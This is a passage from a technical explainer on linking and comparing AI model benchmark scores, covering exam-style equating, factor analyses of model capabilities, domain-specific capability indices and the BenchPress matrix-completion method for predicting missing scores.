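(These figures treat the models' errors as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so some of the luck cancels and the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller. Question-by-question results would show how much smaller, but developers often publish only the total.)

At a slope of 0.1, scores of 98% and 97% imply a capability gap of 4.2 points, almost the same as scores of 70% and 60%. On a 198-question test, the difference between 98% and 97% is about two questions, so a couple of mistakes in the answer key could account for all of it.

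More questions would reduce the effect of luck, but they wouldn't show how the models compare on other kinds of tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a geography test with images, the Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. If a Claude model and a Gemini model shared only SWE-bench Verified, the comparison would probably favour Claude, and if they shared only GeoBench, it would probably favour Gemini. Someone who saw only one of these results couldn't tell whether the higher-scoring model was more capable overall or just better at that kind of task.

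### How errors build up along a path

Each score on a path through several models adds its own error. *multiple link forms* (2014), a text on scaling exam results, calculates the standard error of a path by adding the standard errors of its links. This gives the worst case, in which all the errors point in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variances (the squares of the standard errors) should be added instead.

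In the example with A, B and C, suppose both benchmarks have a noise level of 10 percentage points, roughly the typical error of Ho and colleagues' predictions. Under Epoch AI's formula, in which noise shrinks as scores move away from 50%, the capability estimate from each of the four scores has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. B's lead of 10.3 points then has a standard error of 9.2, or 13 if we simply add the standard errors of the two comparisons. Even with the slopes known exactly, the lead is at most slightly more than one standard error. B is probably better, but it wouldn't be very surprising if A were.

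Extra linking models reduce the error, but only to a limit. If ten models like C had taken both benchmarks, the standard error would fall from 9.2 to 6.5. With an unlimited number it would still be 6.1, because A and B have only one noisy score each. Going below that requires testing A and B on more benchmarks. Running A on H would be especially useful, since A and B could then be compared directly.

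Longer paths give less precise comparisons because each additional linking model adds two more scores. In this example, a path through two models instead of one would have a standard error of about 11 points. Comparisons across many years almost always need long paths. Few benchmarks are informative about both early models and today's best, so the useful paths between them go through models from the years in between.

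Exam boards have the same trouble when each year's exam takes its scale from an earlier one. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, cites a study that found the scales of the SAT, the American college admissions test, had drifted between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016 the SAT's makers linked each new version to four old ones. The result then depended less on any single link, and a bad link was easier to spot because it would give a different result from the other three.

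The same check is possible with AI scores. If one path from A to B puts B 10 points ahead and another puts it 3 points behind, at least one score is unusual or the models have different strengths. A program that fits the whole table at once combines the paths into a single number, which hides the disagreement. It's worth checking the separate paths too before relying on a close comparison.

### What exam boards require

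Equating means adjusting scores on two versions of an exam so that the versions can be used interchangeably. The group that took one version is often stronger than the group that took the other, so both groups also answer a common set of questions. Kolen and Brennan, in a standard textbook on equating, call this the common-item nonequivalent groups design. The common questions show how the groups differ in ability, and any remaining difference in their scores reflects the difficulty of the two versions. A linking benchmark plays the same role as the common questions when two groups of models were tested on different benchmarks.

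The results depend more on the method when the groups are very different. *Linear equating models for the common-item nonequivalent-populations design* (Kolen and Brennan, 1987) showed that, of two standard methods, Levine's gives more weight to group differences than Tucker's. According to Moses, different methods tend to agree when the groups are similar and the common questions correlate highly with the full tests. The groups of AI models that most need linking, such as old and new ones, are often very different.

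The long-standing advice is that the common part should have at least 20 questions or make up at least 20% of the test. Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, found that bias tended to grow as the common part got shorter. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a simulation based on 1,000 Cambridge exams, covered overlaps of 18% to 40%.

Models easily overlap enough if we count questions, since even one shared benchmark can have hundreds. But the questions in a benchmark usually test similar skills. For example, a benchmark with 198 science questions only tests science. It makes more sense to count benchmarks, and by that count the overlap is often too small. Two models with 15 scores each and one benchmark in common have an overlap of 7%. Just under half of the 2025 releases reported AIME 2025, the most common benchmark, so if developers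 chose independently, only about 22% of pairs of models would share it.

There is some evidence that small overlaps can be enough. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated exams with only a few connections between markers. The size of the link hardly affected estimates for the examinees and the tasks, but it affected estimates for the markers more. This is encouraging for AI only to the extent that different benchmarks measure the same thing, as the tasks in one exam are meant to.

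The common part should also be representative, with content and average difficulty similar to the full test. In Ho and colleagues' data, the most consistent overlap came from the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself on many of the same models. Three are mathematics tests, one is a science test and one is a software test. Linking models mainly through these benchmarks could misplace a model that is unusually good or bad at mathematics.

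Exam boards also check that each common question is equally hard for people of equal ability in both groups, and can drop a question from the link if it isn't. An analyst with several shared benchmarks can make a similar check by looking for one on which the gap between two models is out of line with the gaps on the others, but this is impossible with only one shared benchmark.

Equating also requires the same testing conditions, and public AI scores often don't meet this requirement. Epoch AI uses a consistent setup for its own runs, but Ho and colleagues note that the outside scores they collected generally weren't produced with the same agent software for every model.

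Even if all this went well, different benchmarks would still not be versions of the same test. Moses calls the weaker connection between different tests "linking", and its results can depend on who took the tests. For example, the tables that convert scores between the SAT and its rival, the ACT, come out differently for women and men, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total in the comparison but only a quarter of the ACT total. Similarly, a conversion between two AI benchmarks that is based mostly on one developer's models may be wrong for another's. A converted score is best treated as a prediction of how a model would do, with an error attached, and not as a substitute for running the test.

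### What happened when Ho and colleagues varied the overlap

Ho and colleagues required each model to have at least four benchmark scores, partly to increase the overlap between benchmarks. When they loosened this rule, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models came out substantially higher or lower than expected. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a new model with few scores has little effect on estimates in the well-connected part of the network, but its own estimate depends heavily on each score.

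Replacing WinoGrande with other reference benchmarks also changed the estimates very little. This is some evidence that the program works correctly, but almost none that the connections are strong, because a network connected by a single unreliable score could also pass this check. A new reference changes only where the scale's zero is and how big a point is, so without the penalty on large values, the fits should match exactly once they are on the same scale.

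A stricter check would remove the scores that join two groups and see how far the groups move apart. Ho and colleagues come closer to this by leaving out random sets of benchmarks, but they report the result for the long-run trend, not for individual models.

Researchers who control the testing can avoid most of these problems. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li and colleagues (2025) had every model answer every question, so the batches of questions they analysed separately were all linked by the same models. Testing every examinee on every question is rarely possible with humans, who can't answer thousands of questions, and is expensive with AI agents.

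Adding new tests to an existing scale takes less work. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) first places the questions of older benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K on a common scale using a set of reference models. It then estimates the difficulty of each new benchmark's questions while keeping the earlier values fixed. Unlike in the ECI, earlier results then don't change, but any mistakes in the original values also remain.

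## Whether one number can describe a model

Putting models A and B on one scale makes sense only if results on some benchmarks are evidence about results on others. If skill at science questions were unrelated to skill at programming, a model's science score would not help predict its programming score, however many linking models there were.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI took a group of benchmarks in which every pair shared at least five models, and compared how the benchmarks ranked those models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order on both and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

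To describe many correlations at once, researchers look for factors. A factor is a hidden quantity that accounts for part of the pattern in many benchmark scores. Here are four invented models that took a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average | Lean towards mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Q | 30 | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| R | 50 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
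| S | 90 | 70 | 80 | +10 |

Variance measures how much scores differ, using the squared distance of each score from its benchmark's average. Both benchmarks average 50, and the squared distances of the eight scores add up to 4,800. If we replace each score with its model's average, so that P has 20 on both benchmarks and Q has 40, the squared distances add up to 4,000. So one factor, overall strength, explains 4,000 / 4,800, or 83%, of the variance. A second factor, the lean towards mathematics or coding, explains the other 17%.

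The first factor's share of the variance depends heavily on how far apart the models are. If the four models were specialised exactly as before but averaged 35, 45, 55 and 65, overall strength would explain only 56% of the variance. A table that runs from GPT-2 to the latest models will therefore show a stronger general factor than a table of this year's best models, which are the ones most people want to compare.

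### How much the first factor explains

Psychologists have used factors for over a century, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. In human data, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in 591 models from a public leaderboard, after removing near-copies from an initial 3,862. All 12 of their tests correlated positively with one another, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite this result as 85%, which doesn't match the paper.)

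But nine of those 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions, and Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the share. A single factor also didn't fit their data well, so they added a smaller one for knowledge and reading. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance.

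Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined parts of their May 2026 table that have no missing scores:

| Models | Benchmarks | Explained by first factor | Explained by first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 7 | 10 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These shares are higher partly because Zeng and Papailiopoulos used principal component analysis, which covers all the variation in the scores. The two studies with larger samples used forms of factor analysis that exclude variation specific to a single benchmark, and this usually gives a lower percentage.

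The blocks are also very small. Four benchmarks are too few to reveal many separate skills. A block with thirteen benchmarks could reveal more, but only six models took all thirteen, and five factors can reproduce any table of six models exactly. Even if the variance were spread evenly over those five factors, two of them would explain 40%. Complete records exist only for well-known models on popular benchmarks, so the blocks are weak evidence about obscure models or unusual tests.

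Zeng and Papailiopoulos also hid some of the scores in the whole filtered table and predicted them using different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two factors, and two also worked best for predicting newer models' scores from those of older models. They therefore call the table effectively rank-2, meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to approximate the scores.

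Models may still have more than two abilities. Each extra factor adds another number to estimate for every model and every benchmark. With more than three quarters of the cells empty, including a third factor could easily add more estimation error than it removes by fitting the scores better, even if the factor is real. The result is therefore better evidence of how many factors the public scores can support than of how many exist.

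The share also seems to have changed over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement with release date from each benchmark, the factor still explained 77%.

On four of the benchmarks, the share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that, when reasoning models had arrived. We would expect this decline if developers had begun to specialise, but four models are far too few to establish that they had. A narrower range of overall capability would also lower the share, as in the invented example.

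### The second factor

The best-known evidence against a single number is Greg Burnham's 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. The benchmarks that dominated the first factor had positive weights, so it looked like general capability. But it explained only about half of the variance, much less than in the small blocks of data with no missing scores.

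The second factor gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company. It gave negative weights to two vision tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham compared the factors with those from random data of the same shape, and the second factor was only borderline significant. His method of filling in missing scores may also have strengthened that factor. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its filled-in scores will tend to match theirs, making Claude models look more consistently alike than they are.

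But similar patterns appear elsewhere. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' table, the second factor has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models. This factor has little to do with overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is further towards the coding end than the much newer GPT-5.5. Ho and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

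Analyses of other data find different groupings. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 early models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. After Krakauer removed the general factor, scores on the harder tests, MATH and GPQA Diamond, were still correlated (0.59), as were scores on school-level word problems and short coding tasks (0.53). The negative correlations between most other pairs mean little, because subtracting a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally produces an average correlation of about −0.25 by itself. The observed average was −0.24.

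The number and names of the smaller factors therefore depend on which models and tests are in the table. The evidence that models differ in more than overall strength is much stronger than the evidence for any particular list of their abilities.

### Four abilities instead of one

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, whose one-number reconstruction of the ECI was described earlier, also built a version with four abilities to account for human test-takers. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of people and models can be right for both types of question.

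In the four-axis version, each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The program multiplies the abilities by the weights, adds up the results, compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty and uses the same S-curve as before to get an expected score. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on each:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
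|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests, mostly saturated |

As of late August 2026, the best models scored higher than every human group on the science axis, including committees of experts. On the puzzle axis, they scored higher than average people but lower than experts. A single number averaging these results would not have accurately described performance on either axis.

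The extra detail requires a lot of data, but only 6% of the table had scores. The program had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. At first, repeated runs gave different sets of axes. The runs gave the same axes only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that a new model in a family is probably better than the one before. Four of the ten final runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently.

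The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-number version, so the additional axes probably measure something real. But a model's position on an axis can partly reflect the assumptions built into the method. For example, no leading model has scores on the tests that best define the Legacy QA axis, so a recent model's position on it mostly reflects the assumption that new models improve.

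### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a simpler way to show specialisation. The Math ECI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using only their mathematics scores. The software engineering index works the same way with software benchmarks. If a model has a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it scores as expected for a model at 160 on mathematics benchmarks and lower than that on the others.

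A model needs scores on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a value. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty of that value by bootstrapping from the model's scores in the domain. For a model with two scores, half of the bootstrap samples contain the same score twice.

Cybersecurity needed a different approach because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI first refits the whole scale with 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks, then estimates capabilities from the cybersecurity scores. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

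The indices confirm part of the Claudiness result. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations, including recent ones, Claude models have done better on software than their general ECIs would suggest. Their weakness in mathematics may be disappearing. The Math ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general ECIs, a smaller gap than in earlier Claude models. A correction for a developer's usual strengths can therefore go out of date within a few releases.

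These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. Suppose that in a year the typical model's general ECI rises from 140 to 150, while its score rises from 20% to 80% on a mathematics benchmark and from 40% to 60% on a coding benchmark. The general fit accounts for the difference in gains with a slope of about 0.28 for the mathematics benchmark and about 0.08 for the coding benchmark, with both difficulties at 145.

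With those slopes, 80% on the mathematics benchmark and 60% on the coding benchmark both correspond to a capability of 150. Both domain indices rise by exactly 10 points, because the slopes already account for the faster progress in mathematics. Epoch AI warns readers about this. The indices can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models going from weak to strong in a domain relative to other models.

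### When a record covers only one domain

Specialisation makes a capability estimate less informative even when the scores cover a broad range of skills, although strengths and weaknesses then at least partly balance. The estimate is wrong when the scores cover only a narrow range. Suppose Q from the invented table has published only its coding score and R only its mathematics score. Both scores are 50%, on benchmarks with the same average, so a one-number scale would rate the models as equal, but the full table shows R beating Q by 20 points on both tests.

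The first factor explained 83% of the variance in that table, within the range Zeng and Papailiopoulos found in real data. A dominant general factor therefore doesn't make this kind of comparison safe.

The error can also make two identical models look different. Two models might both perform like a 155 on coding and a 145 on mathematics, and get 150 from a balanced set of tests. If one had only coding scores and the other only mathematics scores, their estimates would be 155 and 145. At the best models' recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, this false 10-point gap equals almost nine months of progress.

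More tests of the same kind don't fix the problem. Ten coding benchmarks would only narrow the first model's interval around 155, which is still the wrong number. A single mathematics score would help more. Without one, it is better to call the result a coding estimate and not compare it with the other model's.

Epoch AI notes in its FAQ that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their domain. This happens when the benchmarks they take cover a wide range of tasks. If a specialised model has scores only in its own field, the ECI will overestimate how good it is at everything else.

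### Why scores rise together

Supporters of a single number can reply that it works well most of the time. In Ho and colleagues' data, one capability score per model predicted most well-covered benchmarks closely, and large misses were exceptions. Epoch AI compared the ECI with individual benchmarks and found correlations from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are somewhat too high because the benchmarks are also inputs to the index. Someone who knows only a model's science score can still use the general factor to make a rough estimate of its coding score that is much better than a guess.

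How far to trust a single number on an unfamiliar kind of task depends on why benchmark scores share a common factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which Burnham calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

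Size may also explain the general factor, since larger models tend to do better at most things. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that ordinary factor analysis often measures size. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as one influence on several capabilities. This statistical model no longer needed a dominant general factor, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that derives capabilities from scores alone. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values set during training) and its general factor was 0.54, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the variation in that factor.

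Differences in training could explain the smaller factors. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family can seem better than another just because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. The rankings became more similar for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and one factor then explained 86% of the variance.

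This result counts against the idea that the general factor comes only from developers working on the same targets, because the factor remained strong when every model had the same preparation. It also suggests that some apparent specialised ability comes from preparation. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the factor could largely reflect size. Nobody has run the same experiment on the leading models, whose developers do far more specialised training.

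The cause hardly matters for predicting a score on another popular benchmark, as long as developers keep improving at all the popular benchmarks together. It matters much more for predicting how well a model will do work that developers haven't trained it to do. If the contingent explanation is right, a model could score very well on every public test and still do that work poorly. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

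## Filling in missing scores from other models' results

Matrix completion estimates the missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks without first placing every model on a capability scale. It assumes that a few factors explain all the scores, finds the factors that best fit the known scores, and uses them to calculate the missing ones.

Film services use the same idea to predict how a customer would rate a film. Each customer has rated only a few films, but customers who agree about those tend to agree about others. Netflix once awarded a $1 million prize for the best method of predicting these ratings. With AI, models take the place of customers and benchmarks take the place of films.

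The ECI can also fill in missing scores, as the example with models A and B showed. But it gives each model only one number, so it predicts identical scores for any two models with the same capability. A method with two or more factors predicts higher scores on other coding benchmarks for a model that has done better on coding than on mathematics.

### How BenchPress works

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a matrix completion method called BenchPress for their filtered table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It has four steps.

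1. Convert each percentage to a logit. The few scores that aren't percentages, such as chess-style ratings, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average of its known values and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models that took that benchmark.
3. Estimate a value for every cell with the formula below.
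4. Undo the standardisation and the logit, which turns the estimates back into ordinary scores.

The formula is:

estimate = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + correction

The overall average is the mean of all the known values in the table. The model offset is how far the model's own average is above or below that mean, and the benchmark offset is the same thing for the benchmark. The correction covers what these averages miss, such as a model's particular strength in coding. Each model has two hidden numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has two of its own, v₁ and v₂. The correction for a model on a benchmark is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. (BenchPress uses two factors because two gave the lowest error in the tests described earlier.)

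Standardising gives every benchmark an average of zero, so the overall average and the benchmark offset are both zero in step 3. Step 4 restores the differences in difficulty. In effect, BenchPress assumes that a model will be as far above average on the missing benchmark as on the ones it took, then applies the correction.

Suppose the models tested on benchmark H have an average logit of −0.4, which is a score of about 40%, with a standard deviation of 1. A new model's known scores are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the averages for their benchmarks, so its offset is 0.8. If the model's hidden numbers are 0.5 and −0.4 and H's are 0.2 and 0.75, the correction is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.2. The estimate is then 0.6 standard deviations above H's average, which is a logit of 0.2 and a score of 55%. Without the correction, the estimated score would be 60%.

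The computer has to work out all the hidden numbers from the known scores. Solving for them all at once is awkward because the formula multiplies them together. But if the models' numbers were known, finding the benchmarks' numbers would be an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution, and the reverse is also true. Alternating least squares takes advantage of this. It starts with random numbers, solves for the benchmarks while holding the models fixed, then solves for the models while holding the benchmarks fixed, and repeats. It is looking for the hidden numbers that minimise:

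(sum of squared errors on the known scores) + 0.1 × (sum of the squared hidden numbers)

The second bracket is a penalty on large values, like the one Ho and colleagues used. The answer can depend on the random start, so BenchPress averages the results of ten starts. It fits 434 hidden numbers to 2,604 known scores, or six scores for each number.

The model offset has the same weakness as comparing each score with its benchmark's average. A strong model will look average if it has taken only hard tests, alongside other strong models. The correction has to make up for this and also describe what each model is good at.

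### Tests on hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 12 prediction methods, each with seven ways of transforming the scores. For each model, they hid a random half of its known scores and predicted them from the other half and from other models' results. They repeated this with different random halves, which gave about 20,000 predictions for each combination of method and transformation.

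BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average and about 8 for adjusting that average only for the model's overall standing. A few regression methods were as accurate as BenchPress, but they left at least a seventh of the cells blank because too few models or benchmarks overlapped.

A median error of 4.6 points is fairly small, given how much scores vary between repeat runs and with the test software. It isn't directly comparable with the typical error of 10 points that Ho and colleagues found for their one-number scale, because their measure gives large errors extra weight, while the size of the worst errors doesn't affect a median.

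The models in this test also had an average of 31 known scores each, so about 15 were left after half were hidden. The result therefore gives little evidence about models with only two or three published scores.

BenchPress did about as well on other data. Its median error was 4.4 points on the larger August 2026 table and 2.9 on a table built from HELM, a public leaderboard. Much of the apparent accuracy on HELM comes from its scores being easy to guess, since guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of only 4.1. BenchPress improved on that method much more on the Every Eval Ever collection, where its error was 2.9 and guessing the median gave 7.0.

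For many purposes, the order of the models matters more than their exact scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores hidden, and checked whether the predictions ranked them correctly. They did for 84% of all pairs, and for 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. Finding the very best models was harder, and the predicted top tenth on a benchmark typically contained 72% of the models that belonged there.

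GPT-5.5 was also asked to predict the same hidden scores. For each score, the prompt gave the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models that had taken the benchmark.

| Predictor | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with model and benchmark names | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5, without names | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |

GPT-5.5 was clearly better than BenchPress when given real names, but had no advantage without them. It may have used general knowledge, such as which benchmarks are hard and which developers concentrate on code. It may also have recalled some of the hidden scores, since they were all public. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters because recall can't help predict the score of a test that hasn't been run.

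### New releases and the effect of known scores

Predicting scores hidden at random is easier than the task people usually face, because the table still contains models released after the target, including its close relatives. So Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested predictions for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, using only the 23 to 59 models already out when each was released. For each new model, they revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen scores and predicted the others.

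The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, these medians include the known scores as errors of zero, which hardly affects the 9.2 figure but makes the 2.6 figure much too low.

| Model | Scores in the table | Error with 1 known | Error with 5 known | Error with 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
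| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 models | 34 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores. When ten of the 21 errors are counted as zero, the median is at most the smallest of the 11 real errors, so its median error of 0.5 reflects only the most accurate prediction. For a model with 34 scores, the median is roughly the seventh or eighth smallest of 24 real errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had enough scores that the ten zeros made less difference, and their median errors were 4.2 and 5.7.

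The true error for ten known scores is therefore probably closer to 4 or 5 points than to 2.6. The first test supports this. Its median error, counting only hidden scores, was 4.6, even though each model had about 15 known scores and the predictions could use newer models.

The improvement from one score to five looks mostly real, since five zeros among 34 errors shift the median only a little. A prediction based on one score has about the same error as guessing each benchmark's average did in the first test. After about five, each extra score seems to help much less.

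### Which benchmarks to run

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best set of benchmarks by adding one at a time, each time picking the one that most reduced the error over the whole table. The first five selected were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1. With these five scores known, the median error was 3.9 points. When they allowed only cheap benchmarks, the search selected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, and the error was 4.5 points.

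Both figures understate the error. The search picked the five benchmarks that worked best on this table and then measured the error on the same table, so some of their success is luck that wouldn't carry over to new models. Known scores, which could make up as much as a sixth of the table, again counted as zero error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that the figures don't estimate how well a fixed set would work on new data, and that anyone with a different table should repeat the search. The comparison between the two sets is more useful. Excluding expensive benchmarks raised the error by only 0.6 points, so an evaluator on a small budget loses little accuracy by starting with cheap question-and-answer tests.

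Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, selected benchmarks using some models and tested the selections on others. He compared two kinds of rule. The first, which engineers use to place sensors, selects the set of benchmarks that gives the most information. One version repeatedly adds the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst. The second selects for coverage, so that every benchmark has a close substitute among those chosen.

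Suppose a table has three nearly identical chemistry tests and one unusual test that doesn't correlate with any other. A coverage rule picks one of the chemistry tests first, because its score predicts the other two. The information rule soon picks the unusual test because no other test predicts it, even though its score doesn't help predict any other benchmark.

Smola tested the rules on 11 tables. A coverage rule called facility location was never significantly worse than the information rules or three simple baselines, and significantly better in about half to two thirds of the comparisons. It also worked well for models released after the benchmarks were selected. Its advantage was largest when the budget allowed only a few benchmarks.

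These rules depend on knowing how strongly the benchmarks correlate, which is difficult to estimate from the public scores of leading models. One of Smola's tables had ample data, with 5,452 models scored on all 57 subjects of MMLU. Another, an earlier BenchPress table, covered 83 models and 49 benchmarks but was only a third filled, and he says it had too few shared scores to estimate the correlations well. The evidence for careful selection is strongest where testing is cheap and records are complete.

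Coverage is the right goal for predicting as many scores as possible, but it leaves out unusual tests, whose results nobody can work out from the others. An evaluator who cares about what such a test measures has to run it.

### Which predictions to trust

The error varied about 40-fold between models, so the average error is a poor guide to how accurate any one prediction is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 16 statistical tests to look for the causes. In some, they checked whether a property of a model or benchmark was associated with larger errors. In others, they deleted part of the table and measured how much worse the predictions became. Eight factors mattered under both of their error measures.

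- Predictions were better for models with more known scores, for models that closely resembled another model in the table, and when the table included fairly recent models.
- Reasoning models and high-scoring models were easier to predict than others.
- Predictions were better for benchmarks that many models had taken, for benchmarks that correlated strongly with another one, and for benchmarks on which all models scored about the same.

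Removing every other benchmark on the same topic made no detectable difference to prediction accuracy. A mathematics score can apparently be predicted from non-mathematics benchmarks that correlate closely with it. Removing the developer's other models had at most a weak effect. Models with a similar pattern of scores improve the prediction, regardless of who developed them.

For 127 of the 132 benchmarks that could be checked, the strongest correlation with another benchmark was at least 0.85, but many of these correlations come from very few models. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web searching, have a correlation of 0.99 based on only five models, all of them leading ones. Searching more than a hundred benchmarks for the strongest correlation, while requiring only five shared models, will produce some near-perfect matches by chance. The deletion test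 is better evidence. Errors rose when the strongly correlated benchmarks were removed, so at least some of them carry real information.

BenchPress also uses a small neural network to estimate how large the error in each predicted score will be. The network considers disagreement, meaning how much the prediction changes when other good methods or slightly different settings are used. It also considers support, such as the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark and the strength of their closest matches. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained the network on BenchPress's errors on some hidden scores and tested it on others.

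| Predictions kept | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| All | 4.6 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.1 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.5 |
| Most trusted 20% | 1.8 |

The estimate identifies the safer predictions, and an error of 1.8 points is within the variation between repeat runs. But the safest predictions are often not the most useful. A benchmark on which all models score about the same is easy to predict and does little to tell models apart. An evaluator who skips only the runs whose predicted scores are trusted may save a lot of routine testing but still have to pay for most of the runs needed to settle a close comparison.

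The same network produces a range for each prediction, scaled so that it contains the true score 90% of the time. These ranges are about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 60% typically comes with a range from about 46% to 74%, which would include the scores of many competing models. The ranges are this wide, even though the median error is under five points, because a minority of predictions miss by a lot.

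The ranges are even wider for new benchmarks. In a separate experiment with 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid most of each benchmark's scores. The range that contained the true score 80% of the time was 32 points wide with five models' results known and 23 points wide with 20. Predicting scores on a new benchmark well therefore requires testing a fair number of models on it, however good the rest of the table is.

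### Other ways to fill in the gaps

Researchers were predicting benchmark results before BenchPress, usually from much tidier data. In 2023 Ye, Fu, Ren and Jia found that results on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, were over 95% predictable. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws. Their method reduces each model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few capability measures, then fits a separate equation to predict each result of interest from those measures.

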